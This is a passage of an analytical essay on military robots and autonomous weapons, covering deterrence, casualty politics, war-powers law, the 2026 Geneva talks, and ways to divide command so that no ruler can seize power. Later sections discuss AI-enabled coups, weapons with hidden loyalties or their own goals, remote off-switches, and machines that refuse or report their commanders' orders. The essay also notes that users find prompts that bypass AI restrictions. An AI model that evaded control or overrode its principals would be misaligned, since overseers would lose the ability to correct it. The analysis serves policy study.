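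Gartzke expects wars between robots to be indecisive because each side learns whose machines are better but still does not know how much suffering the other would accept to get its way. The loser can build more robots instead of giving in. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which weeks of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait. A ground offensive then drove his army out in about 100 hours.

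Kosovo is a counterexample. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, and President Slobodan Milošević withdrew his forces from the province. The threat of a ground invasion and Russia's refusal to help him may have mattered as much as the bombing, but NATO still won with almost no deaths on its own side. The war in Ukraine has been long and indecisive, as Gartzke would expect of a war with so many machines. But it has also killed enormous numbers of soldiers, so a lack of bloodshed can't explain its length.

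Gartzke bases his prediction about ground forces on where machines would save the most labour. Aircraft and ships already let rich countries fight with few people, but soldiers on the ground have had to make many judgements on the spot. Occupation takes the most people, and Gartzke thinks the labour it required helped to end European colonialism. If cheap robots could patrol streets and guard mines, conquest might become attractive again.

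Ground robots have spread quickly in Ukraine, but infantry still has to hold captured ground, and no state has yet used robots to govern a conquered population. An army that garrisoned territory with robots might also know as little about the local people as the mechanised armies that Lyall and Wilson studied.

### Attacks on civilians

Gartzke predicts that a side losing to robots may try to hurt the enemy by killing its citizens or those of its allies. If the losing side destroys robots, the enemy sends more. Fighting with robots also shows that the enemy wants to avoid casualties, and perhaps that it doesn't care much about winning, so these deaths may persuade it to leave. Gartzke compares this to the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, in which a Somali warlord's men killed 18 Americans and President Clinton then decided to withdraw.

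The side with better machines might also attack cities. Britain and the United States built bombers before the Second World War partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, and expected to hit military targets. When their crews could not aim accurately enough, the two governments turned to bombing cities.

Since 2022 Russia has used drones to attack civilians on a large scale. In several months of 2025 it launched more than 5,000 long-range drones at Ukraine, many of them at cities and power stations. It has also used small drones to hunt people in the streets of Kherson, which a United Nations commission of inquiry called a crime against humanity. A simple explanation is that drones have made it cheap to reach civilians. A shortage of human targets at the front can't explain the attacks, because Russia had hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers to attack there.

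Iran's attacks on the Gulf states during its 2026 war with the United States fit Gartzke's reasoning more closely. Iran could not reach American cities, so it fired at countries friendly to the United States and much easier to hit. It would have had the same motive even if every American aircraft had carried a pilot. The evidence so far supports his prediction better than it supports his explanation.

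### When a drone is shot down

If drones lead to more confrontations, it matters how often those confrontations turn into wars. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the loss of a crew changes how people respond when an aircraft is shot down. He recruited 28 people with military experience, randomly divided them into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a similar aircraft with a crew of four,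 all of whom had died.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The teams that lost a drone joked about the wreckage, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All four teams still wanted to respond, for example by condemning Katunia at the United Nations or sending fighter jets with later flights.

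Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when rescuers saved the pilot. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anyone dies.

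Real leaders deciding whether to retaliate weigh more than whether anyone was killed. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump approved air strikes on Iran in response, then called them off at the last minute and ordered a cyberattack instead. He said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. But when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, President Nixon sent a fleet to the area and did not strike.

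This restraint can encourage attacks on drones, because a government that expects no retaliation has less reason to hold back. Lin-Greenberg reports that a further wargame confirmed this, but he thinks repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's summary of a talk about his later work, reports that he expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

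Whether drones raise or lower the overall risk of war depends on how many more incidents they cause and how much less likely each incident is to lead to serious fighting. Suppose 100 incidents with crewed aircraft each have a 10% chance of leading to serious fighting, and drones cut that chance to 2%. If drones triple the number of incidents, serious fighting breaks out six times on average instead of ten. If they increase the number tenfold, it breaks out 20 times. Nobody has measured either change well enough to know which example is closer to reality.

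### Whether a cheap threat is believable

States often use force to persuade an opponent rather than to take something from it, which depends on whether the opponent believes their threats. The classic way to make a threat believable is a *costly signal*, an act that shows resolve because it requires a sacrifice that an unresolved actor would not make. During the Cold War, the United States kept thousands of soldiers in West Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion on their own. Soviet leaders knew that these soldiers' deaths would draw the United States into the war.

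By this reasoning, a state that sends robots shows very little resolve. Gartzke thinks sending them may even suggest a lack of resolve, since the state may have chosen to fight only because it could do so without risking its own people.

In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2014) reversed this argument. Sending troops shows that a government is willing to start a fight, but not that it can keep fighting once the public tires of the casualties. A government with drones can credibly threaten to attack every day for years. Zegart later added that drones can make punishment more certain, because they can follow a particular person and strike precisely.

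To test these ideas, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers taking classes at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, according to Stanford, where she works. The officers found costly signals less convincing than the standard theory assumes. Zegart concluded that in long wars, resolve is more about sustaining a fight than starting one. Her survey recorded how experienced officers think about threats, so it is not evidence that any government has given in to one.

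Distinguishing between kinds of threat resolves part of the disagreement between Zegart and Gartzke. Suppose a state would gain 10 if its opponent gave way, and would lose 2 in a drone campaign or 30 in an invasion. Its threat to use drones is believable because the gain would exceed the loss. But the opponent can't infer from the use of drones whether the state would invade, and if it can endure the drones, it has no reason to give way. Zegart is therefore probably right about threats that drones alone can carry out, and Gartzke about threats that go further.

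Zegart's argument applies only when the target has no armed drones of its own, and it concerned advanced drones that were still in development. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, an article on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly argues that autonomous weapons help a strong state make credible threats against a weak one, but change little between states that can badly hurt each other, which still need signals that put people at risk.

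Fewer weak opponents now fit Zegart's description. The Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, have armed drones, and in the spring of 2025 they shot down at least seven American Reapers in about six weeks. Each costs about $30 million, so the United States lost around $200 million worth of drones, but no pilots. It could afford the loss, but the campaign was not as cheap as the theory assumes.

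If soldiers react mildly to the loss of a drone, as they did in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, a garrison of robots would be a poor replacement for the American troops in Germany. An attacker could destroy the robots and reasonably hope that the United States would not go to war over them. An ally that wants protection may therefore keep asking for human soldiers, even if robots would defend it better.

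### Threats that a machine would carry out

A machine can also make a threat believable by removing the choice not to carry it out. Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the theory of threats, used the example of two drivers speeding towards each other. One can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because only the other can then swerve.

Nuclear threats are the hardest to believe, since a state that carried one out against another nuclear power would probably be destroyed in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a survey experiment on whether automation would change this. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more believable and were more willing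 to back down when a computer would carry it out automatically.

In the experiment, respondents only had to accept that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemy that no one could switch the system off, but it would also want a way to switch it off in case of a false alarm. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system still relied on a person. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer.

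The result also matters for smaller weapons. A state could announce that robots along its border will fire at anyone who crosses, whatever its leaders decide at the time. This also removes the risk that soldiers will refuse to carry out the threat. Gartzke's objection that using machines shows little resolve doesn't apply, because the threat no longer depends on anyone's resolve. But the state would have committed itself to killing refugees and lost hikers as well as invaders.

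### How much voters care about their own casualties

Critics often argue that drones remove a restraint on democratic leaders, because voters who don't expect to lose soldiers have less reason to oppose a war. The political scientists Walsh and Schulzke found that this argument rested mostly on studies of earlier wars, so they tested it with experiments.

Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to read a news story about a plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each participant read a randomly chosen version, in which the attack used drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and then rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,202 people from an online marketplace for small jobs.

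Most participants supported the attack whichever version they read. In the representative group, those who read about ground troops had 28% lower odds of giving the strongest support than those who read about drones, after allowing for age, party and other differences. If 40% of those who read about drones gave the strongest support, about 32% of those who read about ground troops would do so. The difference was somewhat larger in the online group. Support did not differ by a statistically significant amount between drones and crewed aircraft in either group.

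Expected American deaths seem to explain the gap. Participants expected more of them when ground troops attacked, but their expectations of success and of civilian deaths hardly varied. Some had read in their stories how safe the attackers would be, which may have prompted these answers, but participants in another experiment in the book showed a similar preference for drones without being given this information.

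These results suggest that drones make voters only a little more willing to start a war, and that air power had already produced most of this effect. European voters may care even less about the risk to soldiers. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone et al., 2025) reports experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. Information about lower risks to soldiers did not significantly change people's support for drone strikes, but moral arguments about drones reduced it.

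But all these participants were judging an attack that had not happened yet. American support for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq was high at first and fell as casualties grew. Drones could therefore affect how long a war lasts more than whether it starts, a possibility the experiments could not test.

Leaders may also worry about casualties more than voters do. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies that found American officials overestimate the public's aversion to losing soldiers. Chavez and Gannon (2023) found that in American military operations between 1989 and 2021, presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use higher-technology means of force. They argue that such means reduce risks to soldiers and give civilian leaders more control over how an operation looks. Drones may matter to a democracy mainly because politicians believe they are safe to use.

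### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

American law also ties limits on the use of force to the presence of soldiers. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours. If Congress has not authorised the operation within 60 days, the president must withdraw the forces, but may take up to 30 more days to do so safely.

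On 19 March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Libya to protect rebels and civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Congress had not authorised the campaign when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired in May, but President Obama continued it. His administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution because there were no American ground troops in Libya, no Americans had died, and Libyan forces had little chance of hurting any. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had disagreed, according to press reports at the time.

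Meanwhile American drones kept attacking, and the Pentagon acknowledged 145 strikes in Libya between April and October, according to Walsh and Schulzke. In June the House of Representatives voted against authorising the campaign, but on the same day it rejected a bill to restrict its funding. Congress could have stopped the war and chose not to, so the legal argument only partly explains why it continued.

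Pilots flew many of the American missions in Libya, and one F-15 crashed there after a malfunction, so the administration's argument did not depend on drones either. But it had defined hostilities largely by the danger to Americans, which would exclude almost any war fought by robots. The Trump administration used similar reasoning in autumn 2025, when its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs passed the 60-day limit. It told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities because drones carried out most of them from too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger American personnel.

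The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* warns that autonomous weapons could make the War Powers Resolution obsolete. A president could send robots abroad indefinitely and claim not to have deployed any troops. Congress could close this gap by counting the harm American weapons do to others as well as the risk to Americans. It would also have to be willing to enforce the limit, and in 2011 it was unwilling.

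### Restraint before drones

Before armed drones, casualties restrained leaders unevenly. About 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War, some 21,000 of them after President Nixon took office in 1969, having promised an honourable peace. The deaths helped turn the public against the war, but this took years. In small interventions, far fewer deaths had a much quicker effect. President Reagan withdrew American marines from Lebanon within about four months of a bombing that killed 241 servicemen in October 1983, and President Clinton announced a withdrawal from Somalia within days of the battle in Mogadishu.

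How far casualties restrain a government seems to depend largely on how important the war is to it and whether the public can punish it. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite losing more soldiers in some months than the United States lost in Afghanistan and Iraq in twenty years. Many of its volunteers come from poor regions, and the government suppresses protest. Robots would save such a government money and recruits, but they would not free it from much political restraint, because it already faces little.

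Robots would therefore probably make the most difference in small wars fought by democracies, where a few deaths have been enough to end an operation. But leaders who get used to fighting without casualties may become less willing to send soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke cite an argument by Harvey Sapolsky and Jeremy Shapiro that each operation with few deaths leads the public to expect even fewer in the next. A country might then use drones often but hesitate to fight any war that needs infantry.

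Other people have sometimes suffered terribly because a state wanted to avoid casualties among its own troops. Six months after the battle in Mogadishu, extremists in Rwanda began a genocide that killed at least half a million people. The United States, determined to avoid another Somalia, did not intervene and supported a reduction in the small UN force there. Robots that could tell the killers from their victims might have made it easier to send help.

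## Rules for autonomous weapons and for who commands them

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing whether a human should control each attack by an autonomous weapon. Many want *meaningful human control*, which means that people understand a weapon and influence what it does well enough to answer for each use of force. The argument about rulers and their people depends instead on how many people must independently agree before a ruler can use a great deal of force.

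Suppose a ruler has a million drones and personally approves every strike. A human controls each use of force, but nobody else has to agree. Now suppose 1,000 officers each command 1,000 drones, which choose their own targets after launch. No human approves individual strikes, but the ruler has to persuade hundreds of officers before he can use most of the drones.

| Arrangement | Does a human approve each strike? | People who must agree before most of the drones attack |
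|---|---|---|
| The ruler approves every strike | Yes | 1 |
| The ruler launches drones that choose their own targets | No | 1 |
| 1,000 officers approve their own drones' strikes | Yes | More than 500 |
| 1,000 officers launch drones that choose their own targets | No | More than 500 |

A treaty that required human approval of each strike would allow the first arrangement in the table and forbid the last, even though the last would be safer for people who fear their own ruler.

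Careful approval would still limit a ruler in a large war, because it takes time. If he worked 16 hours a day and spent ten minutes on each strike, he could approve 96 a day, and a million strikes would take him about 28 years. To approve 10,000 strikes a day at that pace, he would need more than a hundred people, some of whom might refuse.

Armies often spend much less time than this. Israeli analysts in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. At that pace, the ruler could approve 2,880 strikes by himself in a 16-hour day. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls it rubber-stamping when one operator has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day. Even spending ten minutes on each strike would not hold up a coup, which might take only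 a few dozen strikes.

### The talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal group of government experts. In 2023 the parties asked this group to draft the elements of an "instrument", which can mean a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration. According to a UN transcript of a speech by its chair, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

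By August, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said the group's draft was good enough to start negotiating, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In November, halfway through the convention's review conference, the coalition counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating binding rules, so the number firmly committed to a treaty may be smaller.

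The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block the rest. At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding agreement, arguing that the existing laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

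Early on 21 November 2026, the 128 parties settled on a compromise. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had urged states before the vote to preserve meaningful human control, regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

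Supporters of a treaty could try the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, and China abstained. Governments that failed to get bans on landmines and cluster bombs in Geneva negotiated them elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mainly the states that make few of them, and those states might leave if they felt threatened.

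The Red Cross's proposals come closest to limiting how much force one person can use. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict. It would restrict the area, duration and scale of attacks with other autonomous weapons. A limit on scale would reduce what a commander could do with a single decision, but it would not limit how many such decisions he could make.

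### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often think it does. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive bans no kind of autonomous weapon outright.

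The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 mostly regulates how the department approves new weapons. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

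Everyone who takes part in these reviews serves under the president. The directive doesn't limit how many weapons one person may command or require that command be divided, and the Pentagon can change the directive without anyone else's consent. A law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes within 30 days. Congress has a stronger power through the budget, since it could refuse to pay for an autonomous force unless the Pentagon divided command of it.

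### Why police robots are mostly outside the talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons probably does not cover a ruler's use of robots against a protest. It originally applied to wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A new protocol on autonomous weapons would normally have the same scope.

Police instead have to follow national law and human rights law, which is stricter in principle. UN guidelines from 1990 allow officers to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. But the guidelines are not a treaty, and they assume that a human officer makes the judgement. States sometimes give their police weapons that they forbid their armies to use. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for riot control. If states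 took the same approach to autonomous weapons, foreign soldiers would have more protection from them than a government's own citizens would.

In Dallas in 2016, police used a remotely operated robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. San Francisco's city government voted in 2022 to let its police use robots this way, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Humans chose the target in Dallas and would have done so in San Francisco, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied in either city.

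Human Rights Watch wants one treaty to cover both war and policing. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, it argues that a machine can't calm a frightened person or judge whether force is the last resort, and that people may stay away from protests if armed machines are watching. The treaty would ban weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and would require human control over the rest. Human Rights Watch favours negotiating it in the General Assembly, partly because talks there could cover law enforcement. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeated the call shortly before the November conference.

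Such a treaty would stop a ruler from replacing his riot police with machines that choose whom to shoot. But he could still replace thousands of police with a few dozen loyal operators, as long as one of them made each decision to fire. To preserve the chance that enforcers will refuse orders, the law also has to regulate their number and who can dismiss them.

### Lessons from nuclear command

In the last two years, researchers have begun to propose rules about command itself. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a network in which each level turns a broad order into narrower ones. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer a ship, prepare the landing craft and fire at a particular target. People at each level mostly obey, but they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is manifestly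 unlawful.

Automation removes this independence starting with the lowest ranks. The US Air Force is developing drones that accompany a crewed aircraft and take orders from its pilot, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. If a lead drone then directs the others, a human only has to tell it to suppress the air defences in some area. If an army repeated this at every level, one person would end up commanding everything. Torges thinks the danger grows long before then, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. A foreign hacker, a plotter inside the army or an AI system with its own goals could exploit such concentrated control.

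Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which put overwhelming force in the hands of very few people. Torges groups their solutions into three kinds of safeguard and suggests adapting them to military AI.

*Integrity of command* ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. From 1962 the United States fitted coded locks to its nuclear weapons, starting with those in Europe, and a president who orders a launch has to prove his identity with a code. An army of robots would need similar authentication, along with communications that are hard to hack. These safeguards protect against impostors, but they would not stop a president from using genuine orders to stage a coup. They may even help him, because they make it harder for anyone else to redirect the machines.

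*Containment* limits the damage when one part of the system fails or falls into the wrong hands. No single American submarine or launch crew can fire the country's whole nuclear arsenal, which is divided among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles with different weaknesses. A state could likewise limit how many robots each command post can control and avoid running the same software on all of them. These measures would protect the public more from a rebellious colonel than from a ruler whom all the command posts obey.

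*Soundness of command* is a check on orders from the top. More than one party might have to agree before the force acts, or people and machines lower down might refuse an order on narrow grounds such as its legality. This safeguard comes closest to replacing the check that rulers faced when they needed soldiers.

Nuclear states have done least about soundness. Two American officers have to turn their keys together to launch a land-based missile, and a second crew normally has to do the same, but these rules only restrain the crews. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that US doctrine defines nuclear command as authority that the president exercises. He doesn't need anyone's consent to order a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission,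 who also leads the Communist Party, can order one. The two countries agreed in 2024 that humans and not AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but this still leaves the decision to one person in each country, like the ruler with a million drones.

Americans who tried to add a check on presidential orders had no formal power to do so. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. During President Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. That instruction had no clear legal basis and depended on commanders being willing to consult him.

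Torges attributes the imbalance to leaders' incentives. Leaders have good reason to fund authentication and containment, which protect their control of the force. A check on their own orders reduces that control and usually requires their consent. Since 2016, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a president can use nuclear weapons first, but none has become law.

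But leaders' incentives don't always decide the matter. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's approval to send armed forces on combat missions abroad, and successive governments have complied. The rule works partly because German officers would not take part in a deployment they knew parliament had rejected. An army of robots would need some technical means of recognising parliament's decision, which the government itself would probably buy.

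### Dividing command and supply

Davidson and colleagues, whose scenarios for AI-enabled coups differ mainly in who controls the machines, recommend that nobody be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. They suggest two ways to do this. The army could keep its existing hierarchy and put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, the machines could act as one large force, with several people required to approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful orders.

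Keeping the junior officers preserves more of the old check but reduces the savings in personnel. With one officer for every 1,000 drones, a million drones would need 1,000 officers, which is few for an army but many to bring into a conspiracy. A committee of approvers needs fewer people, and its value as a check depends mostly on who appoints it.

Suppose an order needs the consent of some or all of five approvers, who decide independently. Each has a 95% chance of approving a lawful order, since an approver may be ill or out of reach. Each has a 50% chance of approving an unlawful order if different institutions chose the five, and a 90% chance if the ruler chose them all.

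| Approvals needed | Lawful order passes | Unlawful order passes, independent approvers | Unlawful order passes, ruler's own appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 19% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 3% | 59% |

Requiring all five independent approvers to agree almost always stops an unlawful order, but it also blocks nearly a quarter of lawful ones. Requiring only four lets most of those lawful orders through and still stops about four in five unlawful ones. If the ruler appoints all five, an unlawful order has a better than even chance of approval even when they must all agree. A law that sets only the number of signatures therefore leaves out the most important safeguard, which is the approvers' independence from the ruler.

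To guard against machines with a hidden loyalty, Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers, none of which provides enough of the force for a coup. These suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, since one developer could otherwise corrupt all the machines. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to do without one that refuses its terms, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. So companies could restrain a ruler only if each supplier's machines made up a fixed share of the force and a rival's machines couldn't quickly replace them.

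More tentatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The army could use them abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could put down a rebellion. Soldiers could then still refuse orders in the situation where refusal has mattered most. The rule is easier to state than most others, though a ruler would have a strong incentive to describe protesters as foreign agents. Davidson and colleagues also recommend testing the weapons in many such borderline cases before deployment.

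They would add an off-switch that humans could use remotely and that didn't depend on the AI's judgement. If the ruler alone held the switch, he could turn off the units that opposed him, and an enemy who stole the codes could disarm the country. Giving different people switches for different parts of the force would reduce both risks.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a ruler could try to abolish all these safeguards before seizing power, but they give reasons to adopt them anyway. A ruler can't change some of them alone, such as the terms on which a company supplies its models, and trying to remove the others would warn people. Many leaders might also never plan a coup but would take an easy chance to seize power. The limits would have to cover general-purpose robots and factories too, if their owners could quickly turn them to military use.

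### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Another approach is to build the refusal into the machines. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that designers should make AI agents obey the law even when users tell them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to a user and willing to commit crimes for him. Punishment after the event would deter a machine much less than a human henchman, because a machine can't fear prison. O'Keefe and his colleagues therefore want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and think governments should be especially careful to use only agents that obey the law.

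The law already expects soldiers to refuse some orders. In 1956 Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware of a curfew. The military court that tried the shooters held that a soldier must refuse an order that is obviously unlawful, as if a black flag were flying above it. Soldiers generally have to obey in less obvious cases. A robot built to this standard would refuse to fire on people walking home, but it would not second-guess its commander's tactics.

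Wrongly refusing lawful orders, even rarely, can undermine such a rule. Suppose an army gives its machines 100,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. If the machines recognise nine of the ten but also refuse one lawful order in 1,000, they will refuse nine orders rightly and about 100 wrongly. Commanders would soon assume that any refusal was a fault and would demand a way to override it, which is what someone planning a coup would need. With a narrower standard, the machines might recognise only six of the ten but refuse one lawful order in 100,000. About six out of seven refusals would then be right, and commanders would have less reason to demand an override.

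Whether an order is lawful also depends on the facts, and a ruler may control the information the machines receive. He could feed them false video or a false report that the people in parliament are armed terrorists. A soldier sent into the chamber can see for himself who is there. An enemy could also deceive the machines into refusing a lawful order, for example by making a column of tanks look like a convoy of ambulances.

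Law-following machines protect people only where the law does. They might have refused to storm South Korea's parliament in 2024, because the constitution lets parliament end martial law. They would be little help in a state whose laws allow the police to shoot protesters, or where a ruler has packed the courts before giving the order. Davidson and colleagues add that it isn't clear what a machine should do when two officials both claim that the law supports them.

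The greatest worry is who ends up in charge. Dwarkesh Patel warned that if robots can refuse orders, commanders lose some of their control over the army to whoever trains the software. But if robots never refuse, all of the army's judgement is concentrated in whoever gives the orders.

How much power the machines gain depends on what they do after refusing an order. A robot that stays still is much less dangerous than one that arrests its commander, although staying still can also lose a battle. Davidson and colleagues think AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This suggests a compromise for weapons, in which a machine that doubts an order stops and refers it to a judge or another official outside the chain of command. The machine would decide only that a second human has to review the order, and humans would keep the final judgement. There may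 be no time for this in combat, so the compromise suits orders to use force at home better than orders to shoot down a missile.

These rules work only if the refusals are hard to remove. Users still find prompts that get around AI models' restrictions. Companies can often catch misuse by reviewing records later, but Davidson and colleagues point out that one bad response from a weapon could be catastrophic. They conclude that armies should not deploy AI until it is far more robust than it was in April 2025, when they wrote.

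### Military advantage

Governments also oppose limits on autonomous weapons because they want to win wars. Autonomous weapons can cope with jamming and react to a swarm of missiles faster than a person can, and they don't tire or panic. Vision of Humanity summarises an article for a British defence institute in which Andreas Urbanski argues that even China, whose population may shrink by 250 million by 2050, is coming to need fighting machines. Torges argues that if one side automates, its rival may feel forced to do the same.

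Critics reply that autonomy brings new dangers, but some doubt that human approval removes them. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that AI which only advises commanders can still lead them to attack the wrong target or escalate a conflict while they remain formally in control. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, makes a similar case, citing a CNN report about AI and false intelligence during the war with Iran. In the first 12 hours of that war, American forces carried out 900 strikes, or one every 48 seconds. A rule requiring someone to think carefully about each strike would have slowed them down a great deal, as such rules are meant to do, and armies resist them for that reason.

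The military case against human control of each strike is much weaker against dividing command, because dividing command doesn't have to slow any individual shot. A parliament could approve the defence of a border once, and the drones there could then react in seconds. A ruler would need further approval only to send the machines somewhere new, combine forces that normally have separate commanders, or use the machines at home.

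Sharing command has a serious military drawback. If an enemy's first strike killed the approvers, the machines might not respond at all. Nuclear planners face the same difficulty, since they want weapons that will always fire on a valid order and never fire without one. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, Torges may be too confident that armies will willingly adopt even the safeguards that protect their commanders.

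### Checking whether others comply

A state that limits its own weapons wants to know that its rivals have done the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why this is harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Experts on both sides could check the measurements against an objective standard, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for predicting what an AI system will do.

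Autonomy is particularly easy to hide. An inspector who watched a human approve every shot from a drone would learn little, because a software update could remove the need for approval the next day, as with the Korean sniper stations. Counting factories doesn't help much either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that many of these weapons rely on models and tools from civilian research. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even nuclear arms control has weakened, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

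Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures as a more modest start. Governments could tell each other about their research and weapons without agreeing to any limits. This might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not reassure a state that suspected its rival of lying.

Rules about command depend much less on foreign inspectors. A state that divides control of its robots protects itself from a coup whether or not its rivals do the same. Its own legislators, judges and auditors need to check the arrangement, which they could do by testing the software and finding out who holds the codes. They would need a legal right to do this before the machines entered service, because a ruler who already commanded them could refuse the inspectors access.
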